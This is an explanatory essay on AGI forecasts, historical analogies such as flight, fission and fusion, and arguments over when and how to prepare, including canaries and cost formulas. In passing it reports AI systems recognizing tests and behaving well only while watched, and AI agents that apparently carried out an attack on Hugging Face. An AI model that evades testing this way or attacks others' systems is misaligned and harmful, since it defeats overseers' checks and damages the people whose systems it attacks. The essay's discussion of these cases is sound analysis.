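Survey forecasts have sometimes moved later. According to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), most surveys had put human-level AI between 2035 and 2050, but after 2016 the typical range shifted to 2040 to 2070. The next large survey after ChatGPT's release in late 2022 gave much earlier dates.

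| Who forecast | Event | Earlier 50 percent date | Latest 50 percent date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (Grace and colleagues) | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2060 (in 2022) | 2047 (in 2023) |
| AI researchers (Grace and colleagues) | Machines do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2164 (in 2022) | 2116 (in 2023) |
| Metaculus | First general AI system | 2031 (in early 2025) | October 2032 (in July 2026) |
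| Expert panel (Forecasting Research Institute) | Most of the panel agree that AGI exists | Not asked | 2050 (in spring 2026) |

Metaculus's forecast date for general AI fell by decades between 2020 and 2025. It has since moved a year or two later, though benchmark scores rose quickly over that time. The Metaculus question requires an AI that passes a long Turing test, does well on two benchmarks and can guide a robot in assembling a model car. The expert panel's definition is harder to meet in most ways. It requires an AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation and costs no more than five times as much as that person.

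The panel's date also assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The median expert thought this 80 percent likely, so the overall chance of AGI reaches 50 percent when the chance under that assumption reaches 62.5 percent. Under the assumption, the panel put the chance at 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065, which makes the overall date roughly 2057 or 2058. Superforecasters gave 2047 on the same assumption.

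AGI forecasts from expert surveys, a forecasting site and a specialist group differ by more than twenty years, and their latest revisions don't all go in the same direction. The surveyed experts have also underestimated benchmark progress. Those who chose 2050 because they expected scores to rise slowly would be justified in moving it earlier, but those who chose it because they think the scores leave out something important have less reason to change their minds.

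### Flight, fission and fusion

Eliezer Yudkowsky points out that even people about to make a breakthrough may not expect it. In "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence" (2017), he wrote that Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and that they flew two years later. He added that in 1939, three years before building the first nuclear reactor, Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible.

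Wilbur told the first story in a speech in Paris in 1908. He may have embellished it, since Fred Kelly's 1943 biography of the brothers has him saying "a thousand years". In both versions, he was on his way home from a bad season in which their glider produced far less lift than they had expected from the published tables. That winter the brothers built a wind tunnel, tested up to 200 wing shapes and made better tables. By the autumn of 1902 they had a glider they could control. Wilbur had badly misjudged how far away flight was, and the brothers found most of the missing steps within a year of his remark.

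The Fermi story comes from the recollections of the physicist Leo Szilard. When Isidor Rabi, another physicist, asked Fermi early in 1939 about a chain reaction, Fermi called it a "remote possibility", then said he meant ten percent. Yudkowsky's version makes this sound more like a flat denial. At the time, nobody had shown that splitting uranium released enough extra neutrons to keep a reaction going. Experiments in Paris and New York found the neutrons within weeks, and Fermi changed his mind and built the reactor, which first ran in December 1942. Events with a ten percent chance sometimes happen, so the outcome doesn't show that his estimate was unreasonable.

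Fusion power, by contrast, has taken far longer than predicted. In 1955 Homi Bhabha, who chaired the first United Nations conference on peaceful atomic energy, predicted that scientists would learn to control fusion within two decades. Seventy years later, no fusion plant supplies electricity. ITER, the international reactor under construction in France, is scheduled to start running on deuterium-tritium fuel in 2039.

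Fusion is an especially hard case for people who forecast from trends, because its researchers had an excellent graph of their progress. They measure progress by multiplying a plasma's density, its temperature and the time it holds its heat. From the late 1960s to the late 1990s, the best result doubled about every two years. Then it stalled for more than two decades, mostly because the next step required a far larger and more expensive machine. People knew what result they needed and much of how to reach it, but they still got the date wrong. Fusion's defenders blame a lack of money, while AI companies have had plenty so far.

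All of these stories have a selection problem, because someone who wants to show that breakthroughs come as a surprise looks at successes and finds the doubters. Suppose nobody knows how to build any of 100 technologies, and ten of them succeed within five years. Experts had doubted eight of those ten and 85 of the other 90. Then 80 percent of the breakthroughs surprised the experts, but only eight of the 93 technologies they doubted succeeded, or about 9 percent. The stories about Wright and Fermi are evidence about how often experts doubted the breakthroughs that happened, but a person deciding what to think about AGI needs to know how often the technologies experts doubt succeed.

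Flight and fission show that a technology can arrive soon after experts doubt it, and fusion shows that one can remain far off despite rapid measured progress. Even with fusion included, we can't use these examples to estimate how often either happens, because people choose fusion as an example for being a famous disappointment.

### From benchmark forecasts to AGI

There is little evidence so far that people who predict benchmarks well deserve more trust about AGI, though in principle they should. In the 2022 study, the Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between people's accuracy on short-term questions and how likely they thought various catastrophes were by 2100, including those caused by AI. Epoch AI found that people who expected machines to beat humans at everything by 2030 were about as accurate in their forecasts for 2025 as people who expected it later.

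That second result makes sense if the two groups disagree more about what the scores mean than about what next year's scores will be. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil. Erdil, a founder of the AI company Mechanize, expects AGI to take decades. Someone can make a long forecast like his because they think benchmarks are a poor guide to AGI, and in that case even perfect benchmark forecasts wouldn't show which of the two is right.

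Benchmark results can still correct a forecaster's estimate of how fast AI is progressing. In July 2022 Lifland moved his median forecast for AGI from 2060 to 2050, partly because he had badly underestimated progress on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks. Suppose a forecaster expects AGI in 20 years based on the pace of progress, and that pace turns out to be 1.5 times what she assumed. If nothing else in her reasoning changes, she should expect AGI in about 13 years. If she instead thinks AGI depends on a new idea, faster-rising scores hardly change her forecast.

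Sarma and colleagues note that nobody has a track record of forecasting AGI itself. The only forecasts of its arrival that we can check so far are those whose dates have passed, and they were too early. A forecast of 2050 can't yet be shown to be too early. One early test will come in 2030, when forecasts from the 2022 study will be judged by whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom says that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9 percent chance and superforecasters 1 percent. If he says so, the result will favour the experts' forecast by nine to one, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters' by only 0.99 to 0.91, which is very weak evidence.

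## Does preparing for general AI require knowing how it will be built?

Forecasts of general AI differ by decades, and nobody can yet show which are right. Governments and researchers could wait until they know more or prepare now in case general AI arrives first. Supporters of each option usually argue about dates, but they also disagree about whether work done today could help with a system whose design nobody knows.

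### The case for waiting

The AI researcher Andrew Ng gave the best-known argument for waiting in 2015, when he was chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. Overpopulation might become a serious problem there in hundreds of years, he said, once people had colonized the planet. "We haven't even landed on the planet yet!" he said in *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*.

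Ng claimed that dangerous AI was hundreds or even thousands of years away, because human-level AI would need very different algorithms. His evidence was that translation systems had been trained on far more English and Chinese than anyone could read in a lifetime and still translated worse than people. He also claimed that nobody could do much about the problem yet, telling Splinter that it was so far away that "I don't know how to productively work on that". Fortune (2016) reports that he had no objection to committees on the subject but didn't want to be on one.

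The first claim is less plausible now that LLMs translate well and few forecasters still expect general AI to take hundreds of years. But the second claim could be true even if general AI is close. An engineer in 1893 who correctly expected powered flight within ten years still could not have worked on metal fatigue in pressurized cabins.

In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander describes a similar argument as perhaps the best one for working only on present-day AI. The argument is that nobody can fix a problem before they know what form it will take and have examples to experiment on. One of his readers added that fixing today's problems will certainly teach people something about a later threat, while work on that threat may not help with anything today.

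Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to the probabilities used to justify action. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they accept that concrete evidence of an existential threat might come too late, but point out that governments still have to set priorities. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of earlier crashes, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's orbit. For AI, there are no earlier catastrophes to count and no theory from which to calculate a probability, so the estimates are personal judgements about an event too rare for anyone to have a track record of predicting it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 study, the median expert gave AI a 3 percent chance of causing human extinction by 2100, compared with 0.38 percent for the median superforecaster.

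*AI as Normal Technology* argues that governments should choose policies that would help across a wide range of risk estimates, even if the risk turned out to be negligible, and avoid measures that make sense only if the risk is high. It calls this approach resilience, which means acting before any harm occurs so that society can limit the damage when it does. Its examples include incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. The paper opposes keeping powerful AI in a few hands, partly because everyone would then depend on those few.

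A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI Snake Oil, replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, the two of them can't be confident that restrictions on AI would make it worse. Hickman (2024) argues in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that probabilities can be useful for policy even when an event is rare or unique. A government that refuses to use them still has to decide which measures to pay for, and when it won't pay for one, it is acting as if the risk were too small to justify the cost.

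### The case for acting now

The computer scientist Stuart Russell answered Ng in 2019 in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*. He argued that when to start working on a problem depends on how long a solution will take as well as when the problem will occur. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to work on it. He also thought the Mars comparison was misleading, because nobody is trying to move billions of people there, while companies are spending enormous sums on more capable AI. He thought a better comparison was a project to move humanity to Mars with no plan for what people would breathe.

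The asteroid analogy makes preparation look easier than it is, because astronomers could calculate an asteroid's mass, speed and date of arrival, and engineers could design something to deflect it. Russell has a better answer to Ng's second claim, which is to name a flaw that people can work on now. AI systems pursue fixed objectives that people specify, but people can't specify everything they care about. Any future design that works this way would have the same flaw, whether or not it was an LLM.

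Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that people who wait for an agreed warning of AGI won't get one. His essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) discusses a 1968 experiment in which smoke seeped into a room where people were filling in forms. When people were alone, 75 percent reported the smoke, but only 10 percent did when two actors in the room ignored it. Yudkowsky thinks a fire alarm works because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He expects no such moment for AGI, because experts will still be able to explain away each new result. He uses stories about Wright and Fermi to argue that technologies can seem decades away "five years before they show up".

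He was partly wrong about what people would be willing to say. In May 2023, six months after ChatGPT came out, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. But as he expected, researchers still disagree about how close AGI is. The lack of an alarm is a reason not to make all preparation depend on one, though it doesn't show that AGI is near.

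Alexander replies to the argument about a problem's shape by saying that researchers can study small versions of later problems while they are still harmless. His example is an AI that recognized when it was being tested, behaved well during the test, and went wrong again in real use. The example seems to come from an experiment by the computer scientist Charles Ofria, whose simulated organisms evolved to stop reproducing in his test environment, which kept him from removing them. Developers now report that LLMs sometimes recognize tests too, so researchers found at least one important problem years before it appeared in LLMs, in a system that had almost nothing in common with them.

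Some problems may be too distant for us to study even small versions of them. Alexander compares them with the Y2K bug, which arose because programmers stored years as two digits. People in 1970 couldn't have predicted what computers would be like in 2000, but they could have predicted that two digits would cause trouble. If they had used four, nobody would have had to rewrite so much code on a deadline in 1999. If the amount of code that needs fixing doubles every three years, a 30-year delay makes the job about a thousand times as large.

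The Y2K bug shows that people can sometimes fix a problem early while knowing very little about future technology. But they knew the date it would strike and the exact fault, which was that programs stored years as two digits. Nobody can identify the equivalent fault in AI with the same confidence.

### When to start

Waiting to prepare for a problem makes sense when people know how much time they have and how long the work will take. With Y2K, the date was certain and programmers could estimate the work. If people knew that AGI was 20 years away and that preparation would take ten, they could likewise wait ten years before starting.

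The rule fails when both times are uncertain, even if the best guesses are right on average. Suppose AGI is equally likely to arrive in 5, 20 or 35 years, and preparation is equally likely to take 5, 10 or 15. The averages are still 20 and 10. If people start now, they finish too late in two of the nine combinations, compared with four if they wait ten years, as the rule recommends.

They also can't count on learning the true figures while they wait. They may not realize that AGI is less than five years away until it is only two years away, and people mostly find out how long preparation takes by doing some of it.

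A new paradigm could make the warning even shorter. The first GPT paper came out in 2018, but most people had never heard of the approach until ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. A forecaster may expect many years between the first obscure paper on a new idea and AGI, but only a year or two between the idea's first impressive results and AGI, because most of the development will already have happened by then.

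When to prepare is therefore a separate question from when AGI will come. Someone who thinks AGI is almost impossible before 2032 could still want to start preparing now if she thinks preparation takes 50 years, while someone who expects AGI in two years might see nothing useful to do.

### What preparation is worth

As an invented example, suppose preparing for AGI costs 1 and always prevents a loss of 50 that would otherwise occur if AGI arrived. If *p* is the chance that AGI arrives, preparation saves 50*p* on average, so it is worthwhile when *p* is above 2 percent.

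Now suppose that because nobody knows the route, preparation prevents only 10 percent of the loss. It then saves 5*p* on average and pays only when *p* is above 20 percent. In general, it pays when

*p* > *C*/(*e* × *L*),

where *C* is the cost of preparation, *L* is the loss and *e* is the share of the loss that preparation prevents.

Two people who both give AGI a 10 percent chance can therefore disagree about whether to prepare. One thinks preparation works well enough to be worth the effort, while the other, like Ng, can't think of anything productive to do. Evidence about which measures work might settle their disagreement, but better forecasts wouldn't.

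Preparation can also do harm. Sarma and colleagues note that premature regulation might favour large companies, obstruct open-source developers and prevent people from using AI for defence. They add that such harms are easy to overlook, because nobody can count the inventions that people never pursued. If a measure does more harm than good when AGI arrives, *e* is negative and no value of *p* justifies it.

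Another weakness of the formula is that a large enough loss can justify preparing for a very unlikely event. If the loss is 50 million instead of 50, preparation that always works is worthwhile whenever the chance is above one in 50 million. In a 2020 article, Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, called this sort of reasoning a modern version of Pascal's wager, which can justify almost anything. *Response to Oren Etzioni’s “How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization”* reprints the article with replies from a critic, who answers that people wear seatbelts and insure their houses against risks much smaller than the chance that human-level AI will arrive soon.

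That is a fair reply for anyone who gives AGI a chance of several percent. But a reader of Astral Codex Ten complained that people who worry about AGI tend to talk as if it were almost certain within ten years, then say, when someone objects, that even a small chance is worth studying. A small chance may be worth studying, but that doesn't justify plans that make sense only if AGI is almost certain to come that soon.

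### Which measures depend on the design

Some ways of preparing for general AI require much more knowledge of how it will be built than others. Technical alignment, the work of getting an AI system to pursue what people intend, depends heavily on how the system learns and makes decisions, but incident reporting hardly does.

| Measure | What it assumes about general AI | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
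| Incident reporting | People can notice failures and trace them to an AI system | The first serious failure is too severe to learn from |
| Testing for dangerous abilities | Testers get access early, and systems act in tests as they do in use | The system recognizes the test |
| Unemployment insurance and retraining | Workers have time to find other jobs | Machines take over most kinds of work at once |
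| Security against theft | Developers keep the system on computers they control | Others can rebuild it without stealing it |
| Limits on large training runs | General AI requires enormous computing power | Someone finds a much more efficient method |
| Technical alignment | The final system learns in a way researchers can study now | The final design works differently |

For example, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed an attack on its systems on 16 July 2026. Four days later, OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out, and it published an account in August. Reporting the attack and learning from it did not require a theory of general AI.

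Alignment research can also be useful before we know how general AI will be built. Work on how to specify objectives, or on systems that behave differently when someone is watching, may apply to many designs. But a method for reading an LLM's written reasoning may be useless for a system that doesn't reason in words.

Sarma and colleagues recommend measures that would be useful whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2050, and even if it comes from an entirely different paradigm. Their recommendations include government expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways of tracking progress and international forums. They reason that these measures build institutions, whereas a bet on one technical design could be wasted.

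Planning of this kind suits what policy analysts call deep uncertainty, where people can't agree on the probabilities or even on how the system works. Planners look for a course of action that does tolerably well in every plausible future. Suppose general measures cost 0.2 and prevent 30 percent of the loss however AGI arrives. Work on the expected design costs 1, prevents the whole loss if that design leads to AGI, and prevents 10 percent if another one does. With the same loss of 50, the total costs are:

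| Plan | AGI doesn't arrive | AGI arrives by the expected route | AGI arrives by another route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| General measures only | 0.2 | 35.2 | 35.2 |
| Work on the expected design only | 1 | 1 | 46 |
| Both | 1.2 | 1.2 | 32.7 |

Doing both is at most 1.2 worse than the best plan for whichever future occurs. Doing nothing can be 49 worse, and working only on the expected design can be 13.3 worse. A planner can make this comparison without assigning a probability to any of the three futures. But she has assumed that the loss would be large and that the measures would work and take few resources, so a critic who rejects those assumptions can also reject her conclusion.

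Narayanan and Kapoor's proposal avoids most of this dispute. Incident reporting also catches faulty medical software and fraud. If those everyday benefits are worth 0.2, the general measures are worth taking even if AGI never comes.

An ambitious plan that suits very different futures is harder to find. In one future, a hybrid of neural networks and symbolic AI becomes superhuman within months. In another, scientists simulate a mouse brain around 2065 and a human brain around 2125. A testing institute set up today might not be ready for the first, and its current staff would all have retired before the second. General measures depend less on how general AI is built than alignment work does, but they can still come too early or too late.

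### Canaries

Another approach is to prepare a little now and more when a warning sign appears. In the same 2020 article, Etzioni proposed watching for "canaries", after the birds that miners used to detect dangerous gas. He suggested four: an AI that can formulate its own learning problems, one that can drive as well as a human, one that can do a doctor's whole job, and one that can hold a substantive conversation on a rich topic. *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* praised the idea as a middle path between treating the risk as immediate and dismissing it.

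Etzioni thought that once a warning sign of human-level AI appeared, people would have "ample time" to design off-switches and decide what AI must never do. His critic replied that an AI able to do everything a doctor does, one of Etzioni's signs, would already be close to human level, so that would be a bad time to start preparing. The critic compared waiting to funding disease control only after a local epidemic had started to spread.

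AI had already made progress on one of Etzioni's warning signs. To show how little AI understood, he told Amazon's assistant Alexa that his trophy didn't fit into his carry-on because it was too large, and asked what he should do. Alexa didn't know, but research systems were a better guide to what AI could do than a consumer product. A reader of *Response to Oren Etzioni* pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-2 had already raised the best language-model score on a set of similar problems from 63 to 71 percent, compared with about 92 percent for people.

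Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, propose a more systematic way to choose warning signs. Experts first list the milestones on the way to an important event. Machine-learning researchers say where their current methods fall short, and psychologists say which human abilities machines lack. The experts then draw arrows from each milestone to the ones it makes possible. A milestone is treated as a canary, or warning sign, if it has many outgoing arrows or must be reached before something important can happen.

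To try this out, Cremer and Whittlestone took limitations of machine learning that 25 experts had named in interviews and drew the arrows themselves. They chose three possible canaries for an AI that matches an average adult on economically useful tasks. The first is forming abstract representations and combining them in new ways, which they thought would help with grammar and mathematics. The second is flexible memory, which would let a system keep learning. The third is reasoning about things a system can't observe directly, such as another person's intentions.

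The method needs at least part of a roadmap to AGI, and if AGI comes by another route, the warning signs may never appear. Cremer and Whittlestone say their own map is far from definitive. They also acknowledge that the method assumes some delay between a warning and what follows, and that a good map of the missing steps could help people reach AGI sooner.

A canary is useful only if AGI comes by a route that includes it, the warning leaves enough time to respond, and people act on it. If the chances of these three conditions are 70, 50 and 50 percent, the chance of a useful warning, *w*, is 17.5 percent.

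This affects whether waiting is wise. In the earlier example, suppose AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving. People who wait pay 1 for preparation if a useful warning comes and lose 50 if AGI arrives without one. Ignoring false alarms, the average cost is

0.1 × [*w* + 50(1 − *w*)].

If *w* is 17.5 percent, waiting costs about 4.1. Preparing now costs 1 if it always works, so waiting is better only if *w* is above about 82 percent. If preparing now prevents only 10 percent of the loss, it costs 5.5 on average, and waiting is better whatever the value of *w*.

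A testing institute can also make people more likely to act on a warning. If it costs 0.2 and raises that chance from 50 to 90 percent, the cost of waiting falls from 4.1 to about 3.7, including the institute. Someone who thinks it is too early for alignment work could still support such an institute.

### Which warnings have come

Sarma and colleagues propose two triggers of their own. They say planners should reconsider any assumption that AGI is far away if AI systems can complete software projects lasting several weeks by themselves, or if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research.

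| Warning sign | Proposed by | State by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Substantive conversation | Etzioni | Met |
| Human-level driving | Etzioni | Arguably met in parts of some cities |
| AI doctor | Etzioni | Not met |
| AI that formulates its own learning problems | Etzioni | Not met in AI research at Anthropic |
| Abstract representations, flexible memory and reasoning about the unobserved | Cremer and Whittlestone | Partial progress, but no agreed test |
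| Software projects of several weeks | Sarma and colleagues | Not shown |
| More than half of AI research automated | Sarma and colleagues | Depends on what counts as automated |

AI has come closer to some of the unmet signs than the table shows. Google's AMIE chatbot did better than primary-care doctors on most measures in text consultations with actors playing patients, but such consultations are only part of a doctor's job. GPT-6 Astra worked out the hidden rules of unfamiliar games, which is at least a simple case of reasoning about what it could not observe.

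Two working weeks is 80 hours, at most a little over two doublings beyond Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon. The other trigger depends heavily on its wording. Anthropic's figure is 26 percent for work that Claude "leads" but over 90 percent if close collaboration counts too, so a government that had promised to act when AI "substantially automated" half the work could argue either that this had happened or that it hadn't.

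Governments responded after AI could hold a conversation. Within about a year of ChatGPT's release, Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit, and Britain and the United States announced institutes to test advanced models. This was part of the preparation Etzioni had wanted, but it produced no binding international agreement on what AI must never do.

Sarma and colleagues warn against using their indicators to trigger automatic responses. AI had already passed professional exams and saturated difficult benchmarks without any dramatic change in policy. People disagree about what a threshold means once AI crosses it, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody foresaw. Sarma and colleagues think indicators are more useful for regular reassessment.

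AI companies have tried firmer triggers, with mixed results. OpenAI's safety rules include a "Critical" level for cyber abilities, and *Path to Astra* (September 2026) named GPT-6 Astra as the first model to reach it. Axios reported that OpenAI would limit Astra's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers. The threshold did lead to restrictions, though the company began releasing a more limited version two days later. Anthropic once promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but Semafor reported in February 2026 that the company had dropped this pledge. A trigger may therefore not last if the organization bound by it can rewrite it.

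The attack on Hugging Face seems to have changed behaviour faster than any benchmark score has. In August OpenAI announced it had paused some of its training for two weeks, and a US senator later opened an investigation. In September six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police".

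Sarma and colleagues would use different triggers for different policies. Security measures should begin when a system first shows a dangerous ability, because waiting until that ability is widely available could be too late. Help for workers can begin when jobs are actually lost, but governments have to start preparing it earlier because passing the laws and building the programmes takes years. If AGI arrives within the next few years, many of these preparations won't be ready, so Sarma and colleagues would start immediately with those that can be finished quickly.
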